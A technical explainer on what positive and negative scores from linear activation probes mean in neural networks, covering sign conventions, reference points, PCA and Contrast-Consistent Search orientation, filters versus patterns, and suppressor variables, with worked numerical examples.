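# Reading the Sign of Aggregate Activation Probes in Neural Networks

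## What a probe score is and what a negative one could mean

An activation probe is a small function that takes a neural network's internal numbers and returns one score for a concept, such as whether a sentence is in French, whether its tone is angry, or whether the person it describes is a woman. Most probes are linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, sometimes with a constant added. Researchers use probes to find out what a language model represents about its input and to monitor models while they run. At least six situations can produce a negative score, and in most of them nothing in the network is suppressing the concept. Researchers nonetheless commonly read a positive score as "the feature is active" and a negative one as "the feature is suppressed". Both readings can be wrong, but the second is less reliable.

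### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and updates that list layer by layer. The numbers it computes at one layer for one token are its activations there, written as a vector h. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers (banks of simple units called neurons), which transform each token's vector separately.

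The layers of a transformer do not overwrite the vector, they add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the token's starting vector, or embedding, plus the output of every layer so far. The heads inside one attention layer add their outputs independently as well. So at any point in the model

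h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

where e is the embedding and each o is the output of one component, that is, one head or one MLP layer (or one neuron, on a finer count).

Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until a later component adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues report hints of such cancellation. Some neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, and some heads attend mostly to the current token and write back roughly the negative of what they read. The paper presents this only as a possible way of clearing space for new information, but it shows concretely what literal suppression inside a transformer might look like.

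### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

The residual stream has no natural axes. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no general reason to expect any single entry of h to mean something by itself. Researchers look for directions instead: vectors in activation space that they take to stand for concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a sum of features, each with a strength x and a direction W:

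h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The claim that networks represent features in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. People mean different things by the hypothesis. The strong version holds that every feature a network uses has a linear direction, but there are good counterexamples. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which has no negative end. The weak version holds that some features have linear directions, which is true but very hard to refute. A third version concerns pairs such as "king" and "queen" that differ in one concept. It makes three separate claims: that all the pairs of a concept belong to one shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change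 it.

In their survey, Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis separately for each combination of model, location in the model, feature and dataset. Their example is a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes on the same model for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 percent. Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that papers tend to run together. A probe score can support the claim that the feature can be decoded from the activation, but not the claim that the model's later computation uses it.

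### The score and its usual reading

The score of a linear probe is

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where w is the probe's direction, d is the number of entries and b is an offset. If w has length 1, then w·h is the distance that h reaches along w, and b moves the place where the score crosses zero.

Researchers commonly get w in one of two ways. They can train a classifier, for instance by logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until examples with the concept tend to score positive and examples without it negative. Or they can take a difference of means, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. The offset is optional in both cases. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) computed a difference of means from 243 positive and 243 neutral completions per concept, and trained a logistic probe with no offset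 on the same activations.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) gives the standard interpretation of the result: "the further it points along it, the more it exhibits the concept." *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) likewise describes a probe's prediction as how strongly a layer represents the concept. Neither description establishes what a score below zero means.

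*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) describes a system in which a language-model agent constructs probes by itself. Following written instructions, the agent composes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, computes the difference of means, and takes the dot product of the target activation with the resulting direction. According to the instructions, "The score's sign tells which side of the concept the target leans toward", and the magnitude shows how strongly. The agent must also state its sign convention, which is always positive class minus negative class.

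This rule is sensible for gender, the example in the instructions. The positive sentences say "she" and the negative ones say "he", so a negative score indicates male. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested the rule on models fine-tuned to assume that the user was male or female. They predicted the gender from the sign alone and got 94 percent right.

But the same instructions were also used for concepts such as references to JSON objects (JSON is a data format). A text without JSON is simply about something else, so it is hard to see which side it leans toward. The test on those concepts measured how well the scores ranked positive examples above negative ones, which does not depend on where zero lies. So the reported success of the sign itself comes from a concept with two real poles.

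### Three sums in one number

A probe score aggregates in three ways, the most obvious being the weighted sum over the entries of the vector. A negative weight reverses an entry's effect, so a negative entry raises the score and a positive one lowers it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) avoids this sum. It keeps only the sign of each entry, selects the entries whose signs best separate a concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, and scores a token by the fraction of those entries that match the expected pattern. Under this method, a negative entry may well be evidence for the concept, though the score itself runs from 0 to 1.

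Each entry of h is itself a total over everything that the components have written so far. Because the dot product is linear, the score splits the same way:

s = w·e + w·o₁ + w·o₂ + … + w·oₙ + b

If b is zero, a score of −1 could come from one head contributing −4 and the others a total of +3, or from a hundred components contributing −0.01 each. A researcher asking whether anything pushed the feature down would give different answers in the two cases, even though the score is the same.

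Researchers often take a third sum, over tokens, because they tend to want one number for a sentence or document. Balasubramanian and Feizi take the highest token score in one experiment and average the activations of a whole passage in another. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe both options and warn that, with this kind of pooling, a probe on French text cannot distinguish a feature for French nouns from one for French verbs.

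With averaging over T tokens, the complete expression is

S = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_c Σᵢ wᵢ o_c,ᵢ(t) + b

where t runs over tokens, c over components (counting the embedding as one) and i over vector entries. Take a fairly ordinary model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 4,096 entries per vector and a passage of 50 tokens. The sum then has more than 200 million terms, and the sign of S is the sign of what remains after they have cancelled.

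### What a negative score could mean

Six explanations are worth keeping apart.

- Someone labelled the direction the other way round. Multiply w and b by −1 and the probe separates the examples exactly as well, with every sign flipped. A difference of means has a fixed orientation, but principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the data vary most, does not. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* describes settling the matter by a majority rule over labelled examples.
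- The activation is below the reference point, meaning the activation or average against which the score counts as zero. A mildly angry text can score negative against an average over furious ones.
- The concept is absent. If the training examples without the concept were neutral text, as in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, then a low or negative score is just what neutral text ought to get.
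- A contrary concept is present at the other end of the same direction, as "male" is for a probe that counts "female" as positive. This is opposition.
- Another feature, possibly an unrelated one, has a direction that overlaps negatively with the probe's. When that feature is active the score drops.
- A component is suppressing the feature. Some head, MLP layer or neuron lowers a feature that would otherwise be higher.

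Several of these explanations can hold at once. Labelling and the reference point are the researcher's choices, and changing either can change the sign without any change in the network. Absence, opposition and overlap concern what the activation contains. Suppression is a causal claim about how the activation arose. It implies that the feature would have been higher without the suppressing component, which no single score can establish.

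### A two-feature example

Overlap is the least intuitive item on the list, so here is an example in two dimensions. Feature A points along (1, 0) and feature B along (−0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Every activation includes a constant offset of (2, 0). The probe for A uses A's direction, w = (1, 0). The raw score is w·h. The centred score subtracts the offset from h first, which is the same as setting b = −2.

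| Strength of A | Strength of B | Activation | Raw score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2, 0) | +2.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (1.4, 0.8) | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | (1.9, 0.8) | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | (2.4, 0.8) | +2.4 | +0.4 |

When A is absent and B is at full strength, the raw score is +1.4, which is usually read as A being active, and the centred score is −0.6, which is usually read as A being suppressed. Both readings are false because A is zero. When A is at half strength, the centred score is still slightly negative, even though A is present.

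This can happen even with a well-made probe. If B is equally common in texts with and without A, a difference of means gives exactly (1, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0.75) and b = −2 would do better here. It returns the strength of A in every row of the table because B's two contributions to the score cancel. In two dimensions with two features, such a correction always exists unless both features lie on one line. With a third feature pointing in another direction, the probe for A can no longer be at right angles to both of the others.

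Real models are probably crowded in this way. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress many rarely active features into a few dimensions and then recover them. They often found antipodal pairs, which are two features in exactly opposite directions. These pairs arise because the networks apply a ReLU at the output, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If only one feature is active, its negative overlap with the others causes no error, because the ReLU removes it. A linear probe has no ReLU, so it returns a negative number that the network would have set to zero.

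Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give the general formula. Before the ReLU, the reconstructed value of feature i is

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where f stands for the true strengths. With fᵢ at zero, everything left over is overlap and bias. The paper also corrects the earlier picture, in which overlap is mere noise. When Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on which of 10,000 words occur together in Wikipedia text, features that tend to appear together ended up with helpful, positive overlap, so that "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". A probe on such a feature could return a positive score for a word that is not in the text. Negative overlap doesn't vanish either: in their smaller experiment with twelve correlated features, antipodal pairs came back once the network had about half as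 many dimensions as features.

### Interventions

To support a causal claim about a probe score, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes a component's output or a direction from the activations, or replaces it with a reference value. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures the effect on the output.

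None of these is automatically conclusive. In the two-feature example, ablating whichever component writes B raises the centred score from −0.6 to 0. This looks just like lifting a suppression, but A is zero both before and after. Removing A's direction also weakens B, even though A was absent. The centred activation goes from (−0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), so its projection on B falls from 1 to 0.64.

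A probe's score can also change with little change in the model's output, and vice versa. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of a network feed a probe's score and which feed the output, then ablated each set. Removing the parts that fed only the probe collapsed the score with almost no change in the output, except in one of four settings, where a quarter of the outputs flipped. Removing the parts that fed only the output flipped every output but hardly changed the score.

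## How a direction is oriented and what the signs of its weights mean

Labels or a convention determine which end of a probe's direction w is positive. The signs of the individual entries of w are harder to interpret. A good probe can have a negative weight on an input that rises with the concept, because that input helps cancel noise.

### Orientation from labels

The sign of a difference of means depends on the order of subtraction. If a researcher labels angry texts positive and calm texts negative, then w = μ₊ − μ₋ points from calm towards anger, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two groups. If she swaps the labels, every entry of w changes sign. Classifiers' weights also change sign when the labels are swapped. Logistic regression models the probability that an activation h belongs to the positive class as σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to between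 0 and 1. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), swapping the labels turns the best w and b into −w and −b.

This makes the orientation reproducible, but not necessarily informative. For a difference of means, the average score of the positive training examples exceeds that of the negative ones by

w·μ₊ − w·μ₋ = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖²

which can never be below zero. A researcher who split 100 texts into two groups at random would also find that her "positive" group scored higher. To learn whether the orientation means anything, she has to score labelled texts that played no part in computing w.

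### Why principal components have no positive end

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It stacks the centred activations as the rows of a matrix P and, by singular value decomposition, writes that matrix as a sum:

P = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a principal component. The matching u lists where the examples lie along it, and s, which is never negative, gives the amount of spread. Flipping the signs of a u and its v together leaves their product unchanged, because (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ, so the data don't determine the sign of v.

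The software has to return one of the two orientations anyway. *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis* (Damask, 2019) points out that the choice can vary with the hardware, the software and small changes in the data. This affects analysts who repeat a PCA as new data arrive and then use the components in a regression. When a component flips, its regression weight flips too, so a steady effect seems to jump between positive and negative. Damask's algorithm starts with the largest component, flips it if it points away from a fixed reference axis, rotates the whole set so that the component lines up with that axis, and moves on to the next. This makes the orientation consistent from run to run, but Damask notes that determining the correct orientation takes knowledge from outside the analysis.

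Labelled examples usually determine which way a probe's direction points, as with the majority rule in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. The PCA version in that paper uses pairs of one correct and one incorrect program, and takes the first principal component of the differences in activation within the pairs. PCA uses only squared spread, so multiplying every difference by −1 gives the same component, and the labels within the pairs don't determine its sign. The score at each layer therefore includes a factor of +1 or −1, which the majority rule sets.

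A majority vote is reliable when the component separates the classes well. If a component ranks 90 percent of all pairs correctly, a vote over 25 labelled pairs will practically never choose the wrong orientation. If it ranks only 55 percent correctly, the same vote will be wrong about 31 percent of the time. The vote always picks an orientation, even for a component that mainly tracks the length or formatting of the programs.

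### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in 2023 to find out whether a language model represents sentences as true or false, without assuming that the model agrees with human labels. Schouten and Bloem (2025) explain and rework the method in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. CCS uses pairs such as "Is grass green? Yes" and "Is grass green? No". One member of each pair is true and the other false, but CCS does not need labels for which is which.

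Let x⁺ be the centred activation for the "yes" version and x⁻ the one for the "no" version. The probe is p(x) = σ(θ·x), and p⁺ and p⁻ are its outputs for the two versions. In its original form, CCS looks for the θ that makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its denial should add up to one. The second rewards confidence, because without it the probe could return 0.5 for everything.

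Two runs of CCS can find the same line but label opposite ends of it "true", because reversing θ does not change the loss of a consistent solution. Since 1 − σ(θ·x) = σ(−θ·x), reversing θ replaces each probability with one minus itself. The expression inside the consistency term becomes (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 = −(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1), which has the same square. If the solution is consistent, then 1 − p⁺ = p⁻ and 1 − p⁻ = p⁺, so the two probabilities trade places and the smaller value stays the same. With 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the loss is 0.01 both ways.

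When p⁺ and p⁻ don't sum to 1, the original loss differs between the two orientations, but for a reason unrelated to truth. For example, if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.3, the loss is 0.13. Reversing θ changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.7, and the loss to 0.05. Schouten and Bloem use a later version by Farquhar and colleagues, which takes the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Reversing θ never changes this version of the loss, which is 0.05 for both orientations in the example.

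Schouten and Bloem also found that the confidence term does more than rule out the trivial solution. On five datasets where CCS worked well, probes trained with the consistency term alone were only 60 to 70 percent accurate, while probes trained with the confidence term alone reached 81 to 100 percent. Ruling out the trivial solution in other ways did not make up the difference. Their explanation is that the confidence term pushes θ towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. If activations hardly vary along a direction, all probabilities are near 0.5, so each pair adds up to about one whatever the direction represents. Consistency therefore has to be judged relative to the overall variance.

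This led them to a version of CCS that needs no gradual training. Stack the x⁺ as rows of X₊ and the x⁻ as rows of X₋, and let X contain all the rows of both. Along a good truth direction, the two members of a pair have opposite projections, so their sum C = X₊ + X₋ should vary much less than X does. Schouten and Bloem solve

(CᵀC − XᵀX) n = λn

and take the eigenvector n with the most negative eigenvalue λ. The matrix on the left simplifies to X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊. Starting from the differences X₊ − X₋ instead gives the same matrix with a minus sign, so it yields the same eigenvectors in reverse order.

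The eigenvalue method was compared with 30 random starts of CCS on nine datasets, using one layer of the language model Llama-2-7b. It matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was reliable, and elsewhere its accuracy usually fell between those of CCS's worst and best runs. On one dataset of sentence pairs, CCS's accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 percent depending on the random start, and the eigenvalue method's was 82 percent. The eigenvalue method doesn't depend on a random start, but the direction's sign is still arbitrary, since −n solves the equation whenever n does.

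Schouten and Bloem's results on the COPA dataset show that an orientation rule can't guarantee that a direction encodes truth. COPA consists of questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The top eigenvector predicted the right answer only 53 percent of the time, and its most extreme scores showed that it tracked sentiment. "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3, so the positive end stood for unpleasant events. A majority vote over truth labels would still have given this direction an orientation, and a researcher might then have read a pleasant answer as a false one. The second eigenvector was 70 percent accurate and probably encoded truth, although even a truth direction can reverse when a sentence contains a negation.

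### Averaging probes with unmatched signs

Researchers can average the scores of probes from several layers or training runs to reduce noise, but this only works if all the probes have the same orientation. Suppose four correctly oriented probes would each score +2 on text with the concept and −2 on text without it, but PCA or CCS has given each one a random sign. Of the 16 equally likely sign combinations, only one orients all four probes correctly. In six, two probes are correct and two are reversed, so the average is zero for every text. In five, the average has the wrong sign.

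Exact cancellation becomes less likely with more probes, but the average still shrinks. For K probes, its typical size is 1/√K of the real signal, or about 18 percent for 32 layers. A researcher who did not know about the signs would probably conclude that the model barely represents the concept, even though every layer represents it clearly.

The obvious remedy is to set each probe's sign using the same labelled examples before averaging. Without labels, one can choose a reference probe and flip any other probe whose scores correlate negatively with the reference probe's scores. Like Damask's algorithm, this second method makes the signs agree but doesn't show which sign corresponds to which label.

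Another option is to take absolute values. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) analyzed magnetic recordings of brain activity from 28 people choosing between familiar and new options. They estimated the effect of exploring at many points in each brain region. Differences in anatomy can reverse the sign of such an estimate, so the researchers took absolute values before averaging over the region. This prevents cancellation, but it also discards the direction of the effect and keeps noise from averaging to zero. If the true effect were zero everywhere and the noise were normally distributed, the average absolute value would still be about 0.8 standard deviations of the noise.

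### Filters and patterns

Even when w is oriented correctly, its entries need careful interpretation. Schouten and Bloem distinguish two vectors that people call "the direction" of a feature. One is perpendicular to the boundary between true and false sentences, so it is good for telling them apart. The other is the displacement from the activation of a true sentence to that of its false counterpart. The two vectors coincide if all other features are perpendicular to the feature of interest, but can differ otherwise. The eigenvalue method cannot separate them because it returns one vector for both.

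Brain researchers faced this problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the weights that extract a signal from the data a filter, and the vector that describes how the signal appears in the data a pattern. They warn that a surgeon who decides where to cut from a classifier's weights could remove tissue unrelated to the function in question and miss tissue that is involved in it.

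In symbols, a filter computes an estimate of the signal, ŝ = w·x, from the measurements x. A pattern goes the other way, x = aŝ + ε, where ε is whatever the signal does not explain. Haufe and colleagues prove that if ε is uncorrelated with ŝ, only one pattern fits a given filter. For a single signal it is

a = Cov(x)·w / Var(ŝ)

where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the measurements. Researchers often drop the denominator, since it only changes the length of a. The formula is less mysterious than it looks. Cov(x)·w is just the list of covariances between each measurement and the score, so a positive entry in a means that the measurement tends to rise when the score rises.

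Here is an example with two measurements. Let s be the signal and d a disturbance, independent of each other and both with variance 1, and let

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = 0.5s + d

The weights w = (2, −2) recover the signal exactly, because 2(s + d) − 2(0.5s + d) = s. To find the pattern we need the covariance matrix. The variances are 2 and 1.25, and the covariance is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. So

a₁ = 2·2 + 1.5·(−2) = 1

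a₂ = 1.5·2 + 1.25·(−2) = 0.5

The score has variance 1, so no rescaling is needed. The pattern (1, 0.5) matches the coefficients of s in the two measurements. The second measurement rises with s even though its weight is −2.

| s | d | x₁ | x₂ | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

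In the first row the signal is present and x₂ contributes −1, even though x₂ is at 0.5 only because the signal is there. The negative weight removes the disturbance that x₁ and x₂ share, along with some of the signal. A researcher who plotted these contributions might wrongly conclude that x₂ was evidence against the signal, or even suppressed it.

The sign of the weight on x₂ depends on the disturbance. If we change the second measurement to x₂ = 0.5s − d, the disturbance enters it with the opposite sign, and the positive weights (2/3, 2/3) recover s exactly. The pattern is still (1, 0.5), because x₂ depends on the signal as it did before.

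### Suppressor variables

A measurement can get a large weight even if it contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues give the example x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is noise. The best weights are (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0). Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it has no statistical association with the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. The name can mislead here, since the noise is cancelled in the probe's calculation, and a probe can depend heavily on suppressor variables even if the network itself suppresses nothing.

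A suppressor can have a positive weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes differ in their average on x₁ but not on x₂, and the noise in the two measurements is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative x₂ gets twice the weight of x₁. Including x₂ raises the correlation between score and class from 0.83 to 0.92.

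Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general formula for this kind of problem. If the noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weights are

w₁ = α and w₂ = −αc·s₁/s₂

where α is a positive constant. So the weight on the suppressor always has the opposite sign to the noise correlation, and the classes play no part in it.

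They then asked how much importance popular explanation methods would assign to x₂. For a linear model, the gradient is the weight, so it is non-zero whenever the noise is correlated. Pixel flipping, which removes an input and measures how much the error grows, gives α²c²s₁². Permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values between examples, gives twice that. Partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of an input, have a slope equal to the weight. Of these methods, only the pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues had already found in 2022, in experiments on synthetic data, that most explanation methods mark suppressors as important.

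The problem is worse for non-linear models, because the sign can change from one input to the next. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two independent signals, r and q, and a disturbance d. The inputs are x₁ = r + d, x₂ = q − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether r and q have the same sign. The ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals rq. Its gradient with respect to x₃ is r − q, which is positive for half of all inputs and negative for the other half, although x₃ contains no information about the class.

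Gjølbye and colleagues propose a method called PatternLocal for such cases. It approximates the model with a linear one near the input of interest, then uses nearby training data to convert the linear model's weights into a pattern. In the example, this gives x₃ an importance of zero. On a benchmark of images with known relevant pixels and correlated background noise, PatternLocal marked fewer irrelevant pixels than the alternatives. However, it needs enough training data close to the input, which may be hard to get in a space with thousands of dimensions.

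A suppressor is arguably important, because the model uses it. Wilming and colleagues define an important input as one that has a statistical association with the target, but they call the definition tentative. In the two-measurement example, raising x₂ by 1 and leaving x₁ alone lowers the score by 2, and the weight correctly describes that effect. But people who interpret the sign usually want to know whether x₂ tends to be high or low when the concept is present, and reading the weight that way gives the wrong answer.

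### Filters and patterns in neural networks

The entries of a residual stream are correlated, so the same distinction applies to activation probes. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested it on image classifiers using concept activation vectors, which are directions that point from images without a concept to images with it. Most researchers take these vectors from a classifier's weights, which makes them filters. Pahde and colleagues computed patterns instead, and showed that with two classes the pattern is the difference between the class means.

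Researchers compared the filter with the difference of means by inserting artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and recording how each image's activation changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true change than the filter was. The filter was better at distinguishing images with the concept from those without it. A filter is therefore better suited to detecting a concept, and a pattern, such as the difference of means, to describing how the activations change with it. Whether either vector also steers the model is a separate question.

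Pahde and colleagues also found a case where the filter gave the wrong sign. A common test multiplies the gradient of a network's output by the concept vector. A positive result means that more of the concept would raise the output. They applied the test to a network trained on synthetic birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the wing. The network had to rely on the wing, but for some images noise in the filter's weights outweighed the real effect and made the overall result negative, which would have led a researcher to conclude that the wing counted against the class it defined.

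*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) directly measures how closely probe weights align with their patterns in language models, using 150 probes from 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Both values correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees. If the entries of the two vectors behave roughly like correlated normal variables, about 40 percent of the weights have the opposite sign to the matching entry of the pattern. The sign of a single weight is then only slightly better than a coin toss for predicting whether the corresponding activation rises or falls with the concept.

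The weights were also less stable than the pattern. Each probe had five versions, trained on different subsets of the questions. The two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 or 0.84 for the weights, depending on the model, and 0.99 for the pattern. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was also 0.99. This agreement is partly expected, because Haufe and colleagues show that the two agree exactly for a classifier trained by ordinary least squares.

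### Correlated concepts

A pattern removes suppressor variables but not features that co-occur with the concept. If most photographs of horses include a field, the difference of means for "horse" also includes the field.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained ordinary classifier probes for 148 concepts in an image network, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. For every concept, they then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it and used them as the positive examples for a second probe. Although the second probe was trained without any images of the concept, it detected the concept with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probe. The average cosine similarity between the two probes was 0.62. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms,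 had a similarity of 0.44.

The authors conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to what a direction means, and that much of an ordinary probe's success comes from features that merely accompany the concept. They studied one image network, so the exact numbers may not carry over to language models. But a fairly general lesson about signs is that even if a probe passes every accuracy check on its orientation, a negative score for "horse" could still mostly reflect the lack of a field.

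They also describe a problem that is likely to affect language models. Their activations had far more entries than there were training images, and all 148 concepts were perfectly separable on the training set. Many different weight vectors can then classify every training example correctly. The training algorithm and regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, determine which one the researcher gets. Probes on language models are often trained on a few hundred examples with several thousand entries each, so the signs of many individual weights could result from these choices.

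### What the sign of a pattern still depends on

Yadav and colleagues converted their classifier's weights into patterns with Haufe's formula but chose not to interpret the signs. They explain that a pattern's sign can depend on the class labels, regularisation and correlations between sources.

The dependence on labels follows from the formula. If w changes sign, so does a. What is more, multiplying the two vectors gives

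w·a = w·Cov(x)·w / Var(ŝ) = 1

because w·Cov(x)·w is the variance of the score. In the earlier example, 2·1 + (−2)·0.5 is indeed 1. So the pattern always points to the same side as the filter, less than 90 degrees away. The conversion can correct the signs of individual entries, but if the whole probe is the wrong way round then the pattern will be as well.

Regularisation is subtler. Take x₁ = s + d and x₂ = −0.2s + d, so that the second measurement falls slightly when the signal rises. The true pattern is (1, −0.2). Now suppose that a researcher trains a regression to predict s with a very strong penalty on the squared weights (ridge regression). The weights shrink towards a multiple of (1, −0.2), and the score becomes a multiple of

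x₁ − 0.2x₂ = 1.04s + 0.8d

The regularised score still contains most of the disturbance, so x₂, which also contains it, now rises with the score. The formula gives a pattern proportional to (1.84, 0.59). The positive second entry correctly describes the regularised score but has the wrong sign for the signal. Haufe and colleagues make the more general point that a pattern is only as correct as the filter it comes from.

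Computing the covariance of each measurement with the true labels avoids this, because it gives (1, −0.2) whatever the penalty. But the result then describes only the data, not the probe. Gjølbye and colleagues wanted to explain the model, so they used its output rather than the true labels for PatternLocal.

Correlated sources are a problem even with perfect labels and no penalty. Suppose the angry texts in a training set are mostly informal. An entry that tracks formality will then get a negative value in the pattern for anger, even if anger has no effect on it. If the researcher had used angry letters from lawyers, the same entry might well have been positive. Yadav and colleagues avoided these problems by using only the absolute values of their patterns, which show how strongly each brain region is related to the choice but not in which direction.

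## Where zero lies

A direction's orientation determines which way is up, and its reference point determines where up begins. If v₀ is the reference point, the score of an activation h is

s = w·(h − v₀) = w·h − w·v₀

Choosing a reference point v₀ is therefore the same as setting the offset b to −w·v₀, so only the component of v₀ along w matters.

Moving the reference point adds the same constant to every score, which keeps the order of the texts but can change the signs and ratios of their scores. The Celsius scale is similar. Because it puts zero at the freezing point of water, a day at −5 °C does not have negative heat, and 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

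In a linear probe, subtracting a reference is mathematically equivalent to adding an offset, but training may not reach the same solution in both cases. *The Reference Matters* (2026) compared five references for probes that take a network's weights, not its activations, as input. Subtracting a learned reference gave the highest accuracy, while training an offset that started at zero recovered none of the gain.

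### One activation, five zeros

Suppose a probe for anger has a direction w of length 1 that points from the mean activation on calm texts to the mean activation on angry ones. The average projection on w is 4 for the calm texts and 8 for the angry texts. A mildly irritated email to a shop has a projection of 5. Here is its score against five reference points, with invented but plausible numbers.

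| Reference point | Projection on w | Score of the email |
|---|---|---|
| Raw origin (all entries zero) | 0 | +5 |
| Classifier's threshold, halfway between the classes | 6 | −1 |
| Mean over a general corpus | 5.3 | −0.3 |
| Mean over matched neutral emails | 4.6 | +0.4 |
| Mean of the calm texts | 4 | +1 |

The email is the same in every row, but someone who reads the sign as "active" or "suppressed" would call anger active in three rows and suppressed in two.

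The raw origin is the least informative reference here, since even the average calm text scores +4 against it. Researchers use it anyway, sometimes without choosing to. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) takes the difference θ = μ₁ − μ₀ between the average activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and classifies a sentence x as grammatical if θ·x > 0. The point halfway between the two averages has the score

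θ·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2 = (‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₀‖²)/2

so the origin gives a fair threshold only if the two averages are equally long. If their lengths are 101 and 100 and they lie 10 apart, their projections on θ are about 15 and 5. Both classes are then on the positive side, and the probe calls almost every sentence grammatical. Centring the activations midway between the two averages avoids the problem, and grammatical and ungrammatical versions of similar sentences may in any case have averages of nearly equal length.

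The origin can also become the reference point when there are no negative examples. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) computes a difference of means, but sets the second mean to zero when a concept has no obvious negative set. The resulting direction runs from the origin to the concept's average activation, so it includes everything that the concept's examples share with all other text.

A classifier's threshold is where the two classes are equally likely, which depends on how common each was in training. Suppose the projections of both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. With equally many calm and angry texts, the threshold is 6, as in the table. With nine angry texts for every calm one, it falls to 3.8, and the email's score rises from −1 to +1.2. A negative score means that the text is more likely to belong to the negative class than the positive one, given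 the mix of classes in training.

When zero is the mean of a general corpus, a negative score means less of the concept than average. This can mislead when the concept is rare. If the 1 percent of texts about chess have a projection of 10 and all others have a projection of 0, the corpus mean is 0.1. The other 99 percent of texts therefore score −0.1 for chess because chess is absent from them.

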